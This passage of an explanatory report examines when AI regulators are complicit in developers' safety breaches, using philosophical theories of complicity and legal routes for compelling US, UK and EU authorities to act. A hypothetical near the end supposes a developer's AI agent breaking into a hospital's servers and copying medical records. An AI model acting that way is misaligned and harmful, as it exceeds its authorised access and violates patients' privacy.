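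Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, also requires a contributing action, and distinguishes enabling harm from facilitating or condoning it. A certifier enables a breach if it wrongly signs off on a product that can't be sold without its signature. A regulator that learns of a breach and accepts it condones the breach, but may not have affected what the developer did. Critics often call both complicit, but the charge is much easier to support against the certifier, because the sale depended on its signature.

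### Grading an overseer's blame

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. They make blame depend on how bad the wrong was, how responsible the accomplice was for contributing, how much they contributed and how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Lepora and Goodin consider a knowing contribution enough for complicity, even if the accomplice doesn't share that purpose or join in the act. They include permitting and overlooking a wrong among the ways of contributing to it.

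*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, gives the formula in symbols:

CB = (RF\*BF\*CF) + (RF\*SP)

An accomplice's blameworthiness (CB) depends on how bad the wrong is (BF), how much the accomplice contributed to it (CF), how far it shared the wrongdoer's purpose (SP) and how responsible it was for its contribution (RF). RF depends on whether the accomplice acted voluntarily, knew it was contributing and knew that the act was wrong. If any of these three conditions is completely absent, RF is zero and the accomplice bears no blame.

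An overseer can't avoid complicity by refusing to read the reports it receives. Lepora and Goodin hold accomplices responsible for what they "could and should have known", meaning facts that were possible to discover and worth the effort. A regulator that left a developer's incident report unopened usually could and should have known what was in it.

To see how the formula works, suppose a developer skips a promised test for dangerous capabilities and the regulator knows. The breach's badness is 8 out of 10. A prompt warning would have had a fair chance of making the developer run the test, so the contribution is 0.5 out of 1. These numbers are invented, and the formula has no scale for choosing them.

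| The regulator | RF | BF | CF | SP | Calculation | CB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lacked staff and could only have acted by dropping a similarly serious case | 0.2 | 8 | 0.5 | 0 | (0.2 × 8 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0) | 0.8 |
| Had the staff and looked away to avoid a fight | 1 | 8 | 0.5 | 0 | (1 × 8 × 0.5) + (1 × 0) | 4 |
| Had the staff and looked away because it wanted the release to go ahead untested | 1 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | (1 × 8 × 0.5) + (1 × 2) | 6 |

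The regulator that ignored a breach to avoid a fight is five times as blameworthy as the one that lacked staff. The difference comes entirely from the responsibility factor, so the comparison is only as reliable as the judgement that the understaffed regulator had little choice. If its director had turned down money for more inspectors, a responsibility factor of 0.7 might be fairer, and the regulator's blame would rise to 2.8. If the legislature had refused the money, the legislature would deserve some of the criticism.

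Under the formula, an overseer that wanted a breach to succeed would score 2 for shared purpose even if it contributed nothing to the breach. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* avoids this by treating those who contribute nothing as not complicit, so contribution has to be assessed first. The score for shared purpose is also the same whether the developer filed a form late or endangered thousands of people, unless whoever applies the formula adjusts it by hand. The formula is more useful as a checklist for comparing overseers than as a measurement.

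The formula also measures how bad the wrong is rather than how guilty the wrongdoer is. In one of Lepora and Goodin's examples, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim kills another woman. Jim does the worse act, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress. An overseer could likewise be more to blame than a developer. If a small company honestly misread a safety rule, and the regulator noticed the mistake and kept quiet, the regulator could deserve most of the blame for what followed.

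### Failing to challenge the wrongdoer

Donohue thinks a person can be complicit in a wrong without taking part in it or having any effect on it. In her main example, Agatha tells her roommate Brianna that she plans to cheat in an exam. Brianna hopes she won't, but nods along and says nothing. Agatha would have cheated anyway. Donohue thinks Brianna is complicit because she failed in a duty to talk with Agatha about what she should do.

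She calls this a deliberative duty. Such duties include taking care to speak accurately, avoiding conduct that gives others false beliefs, and sometimes speaking up. People can also breach them by how they act, because their actions may express the view that something is permissible. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* (2024) applies the idea to organisations in which many people know of negligent or criminal activity and stay silent.

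Suppose a developer sends a regulator a draft safety report showing that it skipped a required test. An official thanks the developer and files the report. The developer could reasonably infer that the regulator doesn't mind. On Donohue's account, the regulator may be complicit if the developer then goes ahead with the release, even if an objection would have changed nothing.

An overseer's public silence doesn't prove this kind of failure. California's attorney general refused to comment to the press on GPT-5.3-Codex, but an overseer can do that and still tell the developer bluntly that it has broken the law.

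Donohue's account is also very lenient towards overseers that only talk. A regulator that sends a stern letter and then lets the breach continue for a year has challenged the wrongdoer, which is what Donohue asks of a roommate. But a regulator has powers that a roommate lacks, and its office gives it a duty to consider using them.

Donohue's view is less convincing when an objection would have backfired. She thinks Brianna should normally raise her concerns even if this makes Agatha more likely to cheat. But a regulator might fear that a rebuke would lead a developer to stop reporting incidents voluntarily. If that fear is well founded, the regulator should give it a lot of weight, since its job is to protect the public rather than to avoid complicity.

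Donohue acknowledges a rival view, on which Brianna is responsible for her silence but not for the cheating. This view seems right for a regulator that said nothing and could not have changed the outcome, but wrong for one that told the developer the breach was fine. Anyone harmed would have a complaint against that second regulator about the breach itself, as well as about its bad advice.

### Breaches that are already over

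Sanctions usually come after the breach. A fine in March can't prevent a release in February, so failing to impose it can't have contributed to the release. In a précis of their book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Lepora and Goodin say that, for this reason, pardoning a wrong wholly in the past may fall short of complicity. They add that the same may be true of some cases of wilfully overlooking a wrong in plain sight.

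Leniency about one breach can contribute to the next. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the example of criminals who commit another crime because they know that a witness won't report them. The witness becomes complicit in the second crime by tolerating the first.

Leniency can encourage a developer only if the developer knows about it. If an agency quietly closes a file that the developer never knew was open, its decision can't have encouraged the developer. The case for complicity is stronger if the agency told the developer that it would take no action, and stronger still if the developer's internal messages mention this when planning the next release. A decision that becomes public may also encourage other developers.

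Some breaches continue after the overseer finds out, as when a company keeps running agents without the monitoring it promised. The overseer can be complicit only in what happens after it knows about the breach and can act, so the timeline matters morally as well as legally.

An overseer can also do a separate wrong after a breach is over. Gardner mentions profiting from someone else's wrong or helping to conceal it, though he sets these aside as different from helping to bring the wrong about. An agency that hides a finished breach to protect its own reputation deserves blame for the cover-up. (Criminal law has a separate doctrine for superiors who fail to punish their subordinates.)

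### Harm that would have happened anyway

Overseers can often argue that acting would have been useless. For example, a developer with billions in revenue might simply pay the capped penalty under SB 53. This defence is stronger when the overseer has weaker powers, so critics should consider everything the overseer could have done. A court order to stop might have worked even if a fine would not have.

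On Gardner's account, an overseer who could not have prevented a wrong is not complicit for failing to prevent it, because such a failure counts only if the wrong would otherwise not have happened. The overseer may still be complicit for encouraging the wrong. Encouragement can count even if the wrongdoer didn't need it, as long as it had some real effect on the wrongdoer. An overseer's silence might therefore be complicity if it gave the managers confidence, even though they would have gone ahead without it.

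*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* describes a middle position, in which a contribution is "potentially essential" if the wrong would have depended on it in some likely scenarios. A back-up assassin's contribution is potentially essential even if the first assassin succeeds. An overseer's inaction could be too, if the developer's board was divided and a warning might have changed the vote. If the board was unanimous and had already budgeted for the fine, the overseer's contribution would be close to zero.

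A related defence is that acting would have made things worse, perhaps by driving the developer to a country with weaker rules. Gardner considers an arms dealer who says that others would sell the weapons if he didn't, and replies that preventing other people's sales can justify the dealer's own only if that is why he makes them. Similarly, an overseer that held back out of laziness can't use this defence later, even if the developer would have moved abroad.

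The defence gets more complicated when two overseers stay silent. If either could have stopped the breach alone, each one's silence made a difference, and neither can excuse itself by citing the other's silence. If stopping it would have taken both, each can truthfully say that acting alone would have achieved nothing. It would be strange if this cleared them both. Each could at least have asked the other to act, and an overseer that never asked doesn't know that the other would have refused.

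### Blame spread over many officials

The same problem arises inside a single agency. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called it the problem of many hands, because so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. He thought critics should ask what each official did, what they knew and how free they were to act otherwise, rather than put all the blame on whoever is at the top or spread it over everyone in the organisation.

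Suppose an analyst at a regulator notices that a developer has skipped a test and tells her supervisor. The supervisor doesn't want to annoy the director, so doesn't pass the warning on. A lawyer wrongly advises that the agency has no power over the model. The director has told staff to bring her only cases that have already caused injuries, so she never hears of the breach.

The analyst has probably done enough, unless she saw that nobody acted on the warning and had a safe way to take it further. The supervisor is the clearest case of complicity, because he knew about the breach and chose to say nothing. The lawyer's blame depends on how careful the advice was. The director didn't know about this breach, but her instruction made it unlikely that she would hear of one like it. She is to blame for that if she could and should have foreseen it.

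Sometimes an agency has all the facts about a breach but no official knows of it, because one team has the developer's framework, another has the incident report, and neither compares them. It would be unfair to call any of the staff complicit in a breach they couldn't recognise. The fault is in how the agency shares information, and whoever is in charge of that should answer for it. Williams treats regulatory agencies as agents that can bear responsibility themselves, which allows people to blame the agency even if no official deserves much blame.

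Blame also doesn't shrink when more people share it. Donohue argues that Brianna's share of responsibility for the cheating doesn't reduce Agatha's, and a developer is no less to blame because five officials looked away. But Aquinas held that once one person has compensated the victim, the others no longer have to, and that whoever kept the stolen goods must reimburse those who paid. Applied to AI, this would let an overseer that compensated a victim recover the money from a developer that profited from the breach.

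### Passive injustice and the need for priorities

An overseer may do wrong without being complicit. In *The Faces of Injustice* (1990), the political theorist Judith Shklar described one such wrong, passive injustice, as the failure of citizens and officials to stop injustice when they could and should have. She illustrated it with Giotto's fresco of Injustice in Padua, in which a ruler sits still while people commit violent crimes below him.

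For Shklar, the ruler's inaction is itself an injustice. The ruler's critics don't have to prove that he encouraged the criminals or wanted them to succeed. This makes passive injustice a better charge than complicity in many AI cases, because outsiders rarely have evidence of how a regulator's silence affected a developer's decisions. It is also a more limited charge, because the overseer answers only for its own failure and doesn't share the blame for what the developer did.

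The main objection is that every regulator has to set priorities, and leaving some breaches unpunished doesn't make a regulator unjust. Punishment can also be the wrong response. Williams notes that many companies treat fines as a cost of doing business, and that accusations tend to produce ill will and obfuscation. A regulator might achieve more by helping a developer fix its testing.

This objection is right about individual cases, but it only protects an overseer that compared the breach with other work and decided that the other work mattered more. It doesn't protect an office whose investigators had nothing more urgent to do, or justify skipping steps that take almost no effort, such as sending a letter telling the developer to stop. And if one kind of breach comes last every year, the overseer has in effect repealed the rule, which is normally a decision for the legislature.

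Lepora and Goodin accept that complicity can be the right choice on balance. A regulator that ignores a missing report in order to stop a dangerous release may have chosen correctly, but on their view it has still contributed to a wrong if its leniency makes later reports less reliable. It owes the public an explanation, even if it doesn't deserve blame overall.

### A test for a real case

The following questions can be put to any overseer that failed to act on a breach:

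1. Could it have acted on this breach, and did its office require it to consider doing so?
2. Could it have shared in the original breach, or only in the breach's continuation or a later one?
3. What would probably have happened if it had acted on the first reasonable date?
4. Did it tell the developer to stop, or did its words or conduct suggest that the breach was acceptable?
5. Which officials knew, or should have known, and how free were they to act?
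6. Did any of them want the breach to succeed?
7. Did it have a good reason for holding back, and was that its reason at the time?

If the answer to the first question is no, the overseer isn't complicit by omission. If the answer to the seventh shows that the overseer had a good reason and actually acted on it, the overseer may have contributed to a wrong without deserving blame. The other answers show how strong the charge of complicity is.

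The Flint water crisis shows how the test works. The EPA had the power to issue an emergency order and a duty to consider using it. It couldn't have been complicit in the original decision to leave out the corrosion treatment, because it didn't know about it. It could have been complicit in the exposure that continued after June 2015, if an order would have shortened that exposure. Its pressure on the state suggests it didn't want the water left untreated, and its mistake about its own powers is a weak excuse for a federal agency with its own lawyers. On a causal view, the EPA bears some of the blame for the delay. Donohue's view provides little basis for blaming the agency, since it did challenge the state, and Kutz's provides none.

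The theories disagree in other cases too:

| What the overseer did | Intentional participation (Kutz) | Causal contribution (Gardner) | Graded contribution (Lepora and Goodin) | Failure to challenge (Donohue) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator stayed silent, and acting would have prevented the next breach | Not complicit, unless it meant to help | Complicit | Complicit, to a degree that depends on knowledge and freedom | Complicit if it had a duty to speak up |
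| Regulator stayed silent, and the developer would have gone ahead anyway | Not complicit, unless it meant to help | Complicit only if the silence encouraged the developer | Slightly complicit if acting might have worked | Complicit if it had a duty to speak up |
| Regulator objected in private but didn't use a power that would have worked | Not complicit | Complicit | Complicit | Not complicit on this ground |
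| Regulator ignored a finished breach, and nobody repeated it | Not complicit | Not complicit | Not complicit | Not complicit |
| Safety committee approved a release that it knew broke the rules | Complicit | Complicit if the approval had an effect | Complicit, often to a high degree | Complicit |

A regulator that ignored a breach that had already ended could still be guilty of passive injustice. People disagree most about regulators whose intervention would have made no difference. Anyone who accuses such a regulator of complicity should say whether it helped to bring about the breach, which requires evidence of what the developer would otherwise have done, or failed to object to it, which requires evidence of what the regulator said to the developer.

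## Asking a court to make a regulator act

Someone who finds a regulator tolerating a breach may care less about blame than about getting the regulator to do its job, especially if the breach is ongoing. They can ask a court for an order. Courts occasionally order a regulator to take a specific step, but more often they order it to make a decision it has been avoiding, or to reconsider one it made on unlawful grounds. The claimant gets no money, and a regulator that reconsiders can lawfully reach the same decision again.

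A claimant needs standing, meaning a stake in the matter that the court accepts as sufficient. The regulator must also have had a duty to act, because courts don't order officials to do what the law leaves to their discretion. Most claims about tolerated breaches fail on one of these two points.

### The American presumption against review

The leading American case is about lethal injection. Death row prisoners in Oklahoma and Texas complained to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the states were going to execute them with drugs approved only for medical use. They wanted the agency to put warnings on the labels, seize the drugs from prisons and recommend prosecutions. The FDA refused. It doubted that it had jurisdiction and said it would not have acted anyway, because it saw no serious danger to public health.

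The Administrative Procedure Act allows people to sue over a federal agency's failure to act, but makes an exception for decisions "committed to agency discretion by law". In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a refusal to enforce presumably falls within that exception, so the prisoners lost. It gave several reasons:

- An agency has to weigh whether anyone broke the law, whether it would win, and whether its staff have better things to do. It can judge this better than a court can.
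- An agency that refuses to act isn't using force against anyone's liberty or property, which is what courts usually protect people from.
- When an agency does act, the court has something definite to examine.
- The refusal resembles a prosecutor's decision not to charge someone, which the US Constitution leaves to the executive.

The first reason applies well to AI. Judges would struggle to decide whether a developer's test for dangerous capabilities was good enough, or whether a regulator with a few dozen engineers should have examined a different model. But that reason supports deferring only to an agency that has weighed these questions, because a judge needs no technical expertise to see that an agency never opened a complaint.

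Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose but rejected the presumption. He would have let courts review an agency's refusal to enforce, deferring to the agency if it had a sensible reason, such as more pressing problems elsewhere. The FDA had given such a reason, and he noted that the alleged mislabelling affected only about 200 people. His approach has never been the law, but it is closer to the idea of a tolerated breach, which also depends on whether the overseer can justify its response.

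### When the presumption gives way

Congress can remove an agency's discretion by statute. The U.S. Supreme Court contrasted the FDA's case with *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975), which concerned a disputed union election. Congress had written that the Secretary of Labor "shall investigate" a union member's complaint and "shall" bring a civil action if he found probable cause, so a court could check whether he had followed those instructions.

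The prisoners pointed out that the drug statute also used "shall" when it said violators "shall be imprisoned" or fined. The Court refused to read this as an order to prosecute every violator, because criminal statutes commonly use the same wording. A "shall" binds an agency only if the statute specifies what the agency must do and under what conditions.

A second exception may exist for an agency that abdicates its responsibilities. In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court left open cases in which an agency has "consciously and expressly adopted a general policy" so extreme that it amounts to abdication. Its example was *Adams v. Richardson* (1973), in which an appeals court ordered federal officials to start enforcing civil rights law against segregated schools and colleges that received federal money. The Court said such policies might be open to review but did not decide whether they always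 are.

The footnote also left open what happens when an agency refuses to act solely because it thinks it lacks jurisdiction. For a Flint resident suing in the summer of 2015, the most promising argument would have been that the EPA's regional office had misunderstood its own powers, because courts are better at correcting an agency's legal mistakes than at changing its priorities.

Justice William Brennan, who joined the majority, listed other situations he thought the ruling did not cover, including when an agency refuses to enforce a regulation still in force, violates constitutional rights or takes a bribe for its decision. Sunstein (1985), in *Reviewing Agency Inaction after Heckler v. Chaney*, also defended several grounds on which courts could still review a failure to enforce.

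None of this helps much with a single tolerated breach. An agency that ignores one missing safety test has not adopted a general policy. Someone alleging abdication would need something like an internal memo telling staff not to open cases against AI developers, or years of figures showing that staff had never opened one.

Standing has also become harder to establish. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Texas and Louisiana had no standing to demand that the federal government arrest more people under immigration law. It repeated an older principle that people ordinarily have no legal interest in whether someone else is prosecuted. The Court left some room for cases where the executive has wholly abandoned its responsibilities, but did not say what would qualify.

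### Refusing to make rules and missing specific duties

Federal courts are more willing to intervene when an agency refuses to make a rule than when it refuses to enforce one. In 1999 a group of organisations asked the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused, partly because it thought regulation unwise at the time. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court explained why the two kinds of refusal differ. Refusals to make rules are less common and more likely to involve legal questions than factual ones, and the agency has to explain them publicly. Courts still defer heavily to the agency, but the EPA lost because its reasons had nothing to do with the question Congress had told it to answer, which was whether the gases endangered public health or welfare. The Court sent the matter back for a decision based on the statute, without ordering the EPA to regulate.

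An AI regulator could face the same kind of claim if a statute required it to write safety rules once it judged a type of model dangerous. If the regulator refused because the industry was too important to burden, a court could send the decision back and require it to decide whether the models are dangerous. This wouldn't penalize the developer, but it might close the gap in the rules that let the developer avoid a penalty.

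Courts can also order an agency to take a step it has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. The Supreme Court read this power narrowly in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). Environmental groups argued that the federal Bureau of Land Management was letting off-road vehicles damage land that it had a duty to keep fit for preservation as wilderness. The law imposed that duty but let the bureau decide how to fulfil it. The Court unanimously held that judges can compel only a discrete action that the law requires the agency to take, because otherwise they would end up managing the land themselves.

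Under this test, a duty to "ensure that advanced AI is safe" would be nearly useless to a claimant. A duty to answer every incident report within 30 days would be much more useful because a judge can check whether the agency has answered, even though the judge couldn't dictate the answer.

For now, there is little AI safety law for courts to apply in these federal cases. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue AI companies for deceiving consumers, but under *Heckler*, courts normally could not review its refusal to do so.

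### Why state attorneys general are hard to compel

The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't apply to state officials, so anyone who wants to make California's attorney general enforce SB 53 has to rely on state law. California courts can issue a writ of mandate, which orders an official to perform a legal duty, and New York has a similar procedure. Both mainly enforce duties that leave the official no choice. The decision to sue is almost entirely discretionary, and courts don't interfere with it unless the abuse of discretion is extreme.

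SB 53's wording doesn't change this. Its phrase "shall be subject to" resembles the wording in the drug statute that didn't help the prisoners in *Heckler*. State judges aren't bound by that decision, but they would probably also read the phrase as describing what can happen to the developer.

SB 53 gives officials a few specific duties. For example, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of critical safety incidents every year from 2027. If it failed to do so, a court could order it to publish the summary, which might reveal incidents that nobody had pursued, but publication would not itself penalise anyone. Both states elect their attorneys general, so someone who thinks an attorney general is ignoring a breach will often do better by appealing to legislators and voters than by going to court.

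### Britain reviews refusals but rarely overturns them

English courts have no presumption against reviewing a regulator's refusal to act. A claimant needs only a "sufficient interest" in the matter, which campaign groups can often show, and must file promptly and in any event within three months. The court considers whether the regulator misread its powers, ignored something relevant, acted unfairly or reached a decision that no reasonable regulator could have reached.

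In practice claimants seldom win. In *Corner House* (2008), for example, the House of Lords upheld the Serious Fraud Office director's decision to drop a bribery investigation into BAE Systems' arms deals with Saudi Arabia after Saudi officials threatened to end cooperation against terrorism. The Lords accepted that he could give priority to the risk to British lives, and stressed that courts should interfere with such decisions only in exceptional cases.

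The reasons are similar to the American ones. Judges don't know what else the regulator's staff would be doing, and Parliament gave the choice to the regulator. But a regulator can't refuse to enforce a law altogether. In 1968 Raymond Blackburn, a former MP, challenged the London police over a policy of not enforcing gambling laws in clubs. The Court of Appeal said that a chief officer has a duty to enforce the law, and that the court would step in if one decided, say, never to prosecute minor thefts. It made no order against the police, because they had already withdrawn the policy.

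Claimants are more likely to succeed when the fault is in how the regulator reached its decision. In 2000 the High Court overturned a decision not to prosecute anyone over the death of a prisoner, Alton Manning, partly because prosecutors had not dealt with important points in the evidence. The prosecutors then had to decide again. A British regulator that dismissed a complaint about an AI company without looking at the main evidence would be vulnerable to the same kind of challenge.

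Even a statutory right to complain may not produce a finding. In *Delo* (2023), a man complained to the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, that a payments company had withheld some of his personal data. The Commissioner looked at the correspondence, thought the company had probably complied and took it no further. The Court of Appeal held that this was enough, because the Commissioner had to consider the complaint and report an outcome but didn't have to decide whether the company had broken the law.

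Judicial review can't give a regulator powers it doesn't have, so no British court could order the AI Security Institute to stop the release of an untested model.

### Suing the European Commission for failing to act

Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union creates a legal action specifically for failures to act. It can be brought against the Commission, and therefore against its AI Office.

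The claimant first has to write to the Commission, calling on it to take a specific step. The Commission then has two months to define its position. If it doesn't, the claimant has another two months to sue. Private claimants sue in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. If the claimant wins, the court declares the failure unlawful and the Commission has to comply with the judgment.

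Officials who reply only that they are still looking into the matter have not defined a position. A clear refusal counts as defining one and ends the failure to act, even though the claimant hasn't got what they asked for. The claimant then has to ask the court to annul the refusal in a separate action, which has its own two-month time limit.

Standing is the harder part. Under Article 265, private claimants can complain only that the Commission failed to address a binding act to them. The courts have widened this to acts that would have concerned the claimant "directly and individually". Since a 1963 case about a fruit importer, individual concern has meant that something distinguishes the claimant from everyone else, much as if the act named them. An order to test a model would be addressed to its developer, so a user would have to rely on the wider test, and one worried user out of millions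 has nothing to distinguish them from the rest.

A member state such as France, or another EU institution such as the European Parliament, could bring the action without showing any special stake. It would still have to identify a duty that the Commission had failed to perform, and the Commission "may" fine model providers but doesn't have to.

Competition law offers a partial way round the standing problem. Companies with a legitimate interest can complain to the Commission about, for example, a cartel. In *Automec* (1992), the EU's lower court held that the Commission need not investigate every complaint, but must examine each one carefully and give reasons if it rejects it. The complainant can challenge those reasons in court because competition law gives complainants a formal role in the procedure. The AI Act may or may not give them a similar role.

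### How data protection law deals with an idle authority

Under Article 77 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can complain to a data protection authority if they think someone has unlawfully handled their data. Under Article 78, they can go to court if the authority doesn't deal with the complaint, or doesn't tell them about its progress or outcome within three months. They can also challenge a binding decision that goes against them.

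The *Land Hessen* case concerned how much a complainant can demand of a regulator. An employee of a German savings bank had repeatedly looked at a customer's data without permission. The bank told the data protection authority of the state of Hesse but not the customer, who found out by chance and complained in July 2020. By then the bank had disciplined the employee, who had confirmed in writing that she hadn't copied the data or passed it on. The authority took no action against the bank. The customer sued, arguing that an authority must act once it has established a breach, and that this one should have fined the bank.

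The EU's Court of Justice rejected this in September 2024, but its judgment, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-768/21 Land Hessen* (2024), is still fairly demanding. An authority that finds a breach must respond appropriately to remedy it, and must use its powers where doing so is appropriate, necessary and proportionate. It may refrain from using them only in exceptional cases, when the company has already fixed the problem, future compliance is assured and leniency won't undermine strong enforcement. The Court's press release on the case, *Personal data protection* (2024), likewise emphasises measures the company took on its own initiative.

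So complainants can't require the authority to impose a fine, but they can have a court check whether it handled the complaint diligently and stayed within its discretion. The Council of the European Union's copy of the judgment describes this as "full judicial review". The case is a good legal example of the difference between leniency and tolerance. Hesse's authority had a reason for not acting against the bank, and a judge could examine it. A developer that skipped a safety test could expect similar treatment if it ran the test as soon as someone noticed and changed its release procedure, but not if it still hadn't run the test a year later.

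### What the AI Act gives complainants

Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, the body that polices AI systems on the market. But authorities need only take complaints "into account" in their work and handle them under their own procedures. The article sets no deadline, does not require authorities to report an outcome, and gives complainants no right to go to court if an authority fails to respond. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces this text as it stood after the 2026 amendments.

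It also works badly for complaints about models. The Act separates AI models from the AI systems built on them, such as chatbots, and puts the duties of model providers in Articles 53 to 55. These include evaluating the most advanced models and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page tells the public not to use the form for infringements of those articles. An ordinary person therefore can't use it to make the complaints most relevant to frontier safety.

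Complaints about model providers go through Article 89(2), which only downstream providers can use, meaning those who offer an AI system built on someone else's model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires complainants to explain why they qualify, give reasons for the complaint and provide enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged infringement. The Commission commits to examining complaints and telling complainants if theirs are ineligible, but it doesn't promise a decision on eligible complaints or set itself a deadline.

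Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a third channel, which lets people who work for or with a provider report anonymously. They can follow their report's progress through a secure inbox, which is more than other complainants get, but the channel doesn't give them a way to challenge inaction either.

The 2026 amendments were an obvious chance to add something like the GDPR's Article 78, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) instead gave national authorities a right to an answer from the AI Office. It made the Office solely responsible for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. A national authority with well-founded reasons to suspect a breach involving one of these systems can ask the Office to step in. The Office then has at most four months to say that it will use its powers or explain why it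 won't.

That is the closest the Act comes to Article 78, and it still falls well short. The reasons go to the national authority, which need not disclose them. When a member of the public complains about the same systems, the amended Act provides only that the AI Office "may" use its powers.

The European Union did include one firmer duty. Once the AI Office finds that the provider of such a system has broken the Act, it "shall" adopt a decision saying so and, where relevant, order the provider to comply. Fines remain optional. A finding also triggered a duty under the American union election statute, but the Secretary of Labor had to investigate first, while the AI Office can avoid its duty by never reaching a finding. The Office's powers over these systems expire five years after a breach, or five years after a continuing breach stops, so if it never investigates, it could eventually lose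 the power to do so.

The AI Act contains neither the GDPR's duty to report outcomes nor its right to sue. A court would probably treat this as deliberate, because EU legislators had the GDPR to draw on when they wrote the Act. A complainant could still argue that a right to complain must come with a remedy. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees an effective remedy to anyone whose rights under EU law have been violated, and Article 85 of the AI Act preserves "other administrative or judicial remedies", though preserving other remedies doesn't create a new one. The argument is stronger against national authorities, because many countries already let people sue an administration that doesn't answer them.

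Downstream providers have the best argument. They have a specific right to complain about a particular provider, they must give reasons, and they may depend commercially on the model, so their complaint looks more like a competition complaint than a letter from a member of the public. If the Commission rejected it without reasons, a court might well extend *Automec* to it, but this would be new law.

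### Complaining to the European Ombudsman

The European Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions, including unexplained delay, failure to reply and failure to give reasons. Any EU citizen or resident can complain, without showing individual concern or hiring a lawyer. They have to contact the institution first and complain to the Ombudsman within two years of learning the facts. The Ombudsman can't investigate matters already before a court.

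The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* shows how this can work for AI. A member of the European Parliament noticed that the AI Act requires model providers to keep up-to-date information on energy consumption, while the code of practice seemed to exempt them in some circumstances. The Commission replied that it could only assess the code as a whole. The Ombudswoman opened an inquiry, asked the Commission to address the specific concern and explain how it views its own powers, and requested a meeting by 20 March 2026.

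The complaint was about a gap in the code rather than a breach by a particular company, but an individual could use the same procedure if the AI Office ignored a well-documented report. The Ombudsman can't order the Commission to act, but can criticise it and recommend that it reply, which may be enough for someone who mainly wants an explanation.

### An example: one person against the AI Office

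Suppose Clara, who lives in Lisbon, reads a developer's published documents and concludes that the developer released one of the most advanced models without the evaluation that Article 55 requires. She writes to the AI Office and gets no reply. She doesn't work in the industry, and the model has done her no particular harm.

| Route | What Clara needs | Where it closes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Office complaints tool | Her name and contact details, the country and a description of the infringement | The tool excludes Articles 53 to 55 |
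| Downstream provider complaint | To offer an AI system built on the model | She doesn't offer one |
| Whistleblower tool | A professional connection to the provider | She is an outsider |
| Request by a national authority | An authority willing to take up her concern | The four-month limit covers AI systems, and the answer goes to the authority |
| Action for failure to act | A formal call to act, two months without a position, then a claim within two months | She lacks individual concern, and the Commission has no clear duty to sanction the provider |
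| Data protection complaint | A breach involving her own personal data | A missing safety evaluation doesn't involve her data |
| European Ombudsman | An earlier approach to the Commission, and a complaint within two years | The Ombudsman can't give binding orders |

Clara could start with a better letter. It should name the model and the article, attach the evidence, ask for a specific step, such as requesting the developer's evaluation records, and state that it is a call to act under Article 265. If the Commission receives it on 1 February 2027, it has until 1 April to define its position, and she then has until 1 June to sue. If she sued, she would almost certainly lose for lack of standing and might have to pay the Commission's costs. But the letter would take little effort, and she would at least learn from a reply whether the Office thinks there was no breach, thinks the Act doesn't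 apply, or has other priorities.

If nobody replies, the Ombudsman is her most realistic option. Complaining there doesn't stop the court deadline from running, so she should decide before 1 June that she isn't going to sue. (Claiming damages from the Commission is a separate action, and she has no loss to claim for.)

She would do even better with an ally. A small Portuguese company that sells a medical chatbot built on the model could file the Article 89(2) complaint that she can't, and would be a more credible claimant if the Commission ignored that complaint. Portugal's government could go to court without proving individual concern. Portugal's market surveillance authority could also ask the Commission to use its powers over the model, although the four-month deadline that applies to systems would not apply.

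Clara would have other options if the facts were different. If the provider's own chatbot also broke a rule for AI systems, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine, she could use the complaints tool for that breach. If one of the developer's agents had broken into a hospital's servers and copied her medical records, she could complain to a data protection authority and take the authority to court if it didn't respond within three months. The court could then make the authority deal with the copying of her records, but the missing evaluation would still be a matter for the AI Office.

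## Claiming damages from a regulator in the United States

Someone already harmed by a breach that a regulator tolerated will usually want money, and may seek it from the regulator if the developer can't pay. The US government is immune from damages claims unless Congress has agreed to them. Congress agreed to many in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, but kept the government's immunity for policy decisions, which include much of what regulators do.

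Claimants sue the United States rather than the agency or the official. They must first file a claim with the agency, normally within two years, and can go to court once the agency has rejected it or left it undecided for six months. A judge hears the case without a jury and can't award punitive damages.

Some claims fail at the first of these steps. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ruled against 350 adults in *In re Flint Water Cases* because they had not given the government adequate notice of their claims before suing.

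### The private-person test and the Good Samaritan rule

The Act makes the United States liable only where a private person would be liable under the law of the state where the act or omission took place. Private people don't regulate water suppliers or AI developers, so courts look for the nearest equivalent, such as a company that inspects someone else's factory for hazards.

Such a company usually has no duty to protect strangers, but under the Good Samaritan rule, anyone who takes on a service that they should know is necessary to protect other people must perform it with reasonable care. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Burgess v. United States* (2019), set out Michigan's version of the rule. The claimant must have suffered physical harm through the defendant's carelessness, and must also show one of the following:

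- The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- The defendant had taken over a duty that someone else owed the claimant.
- The harm happened because someone relied on the service.

The rule could help a patient injured by a faulty AI system. It would be much less useful to Hugging Face, because a break-in to a company's servers may cause heavy losses without physically harming anyone or anything.

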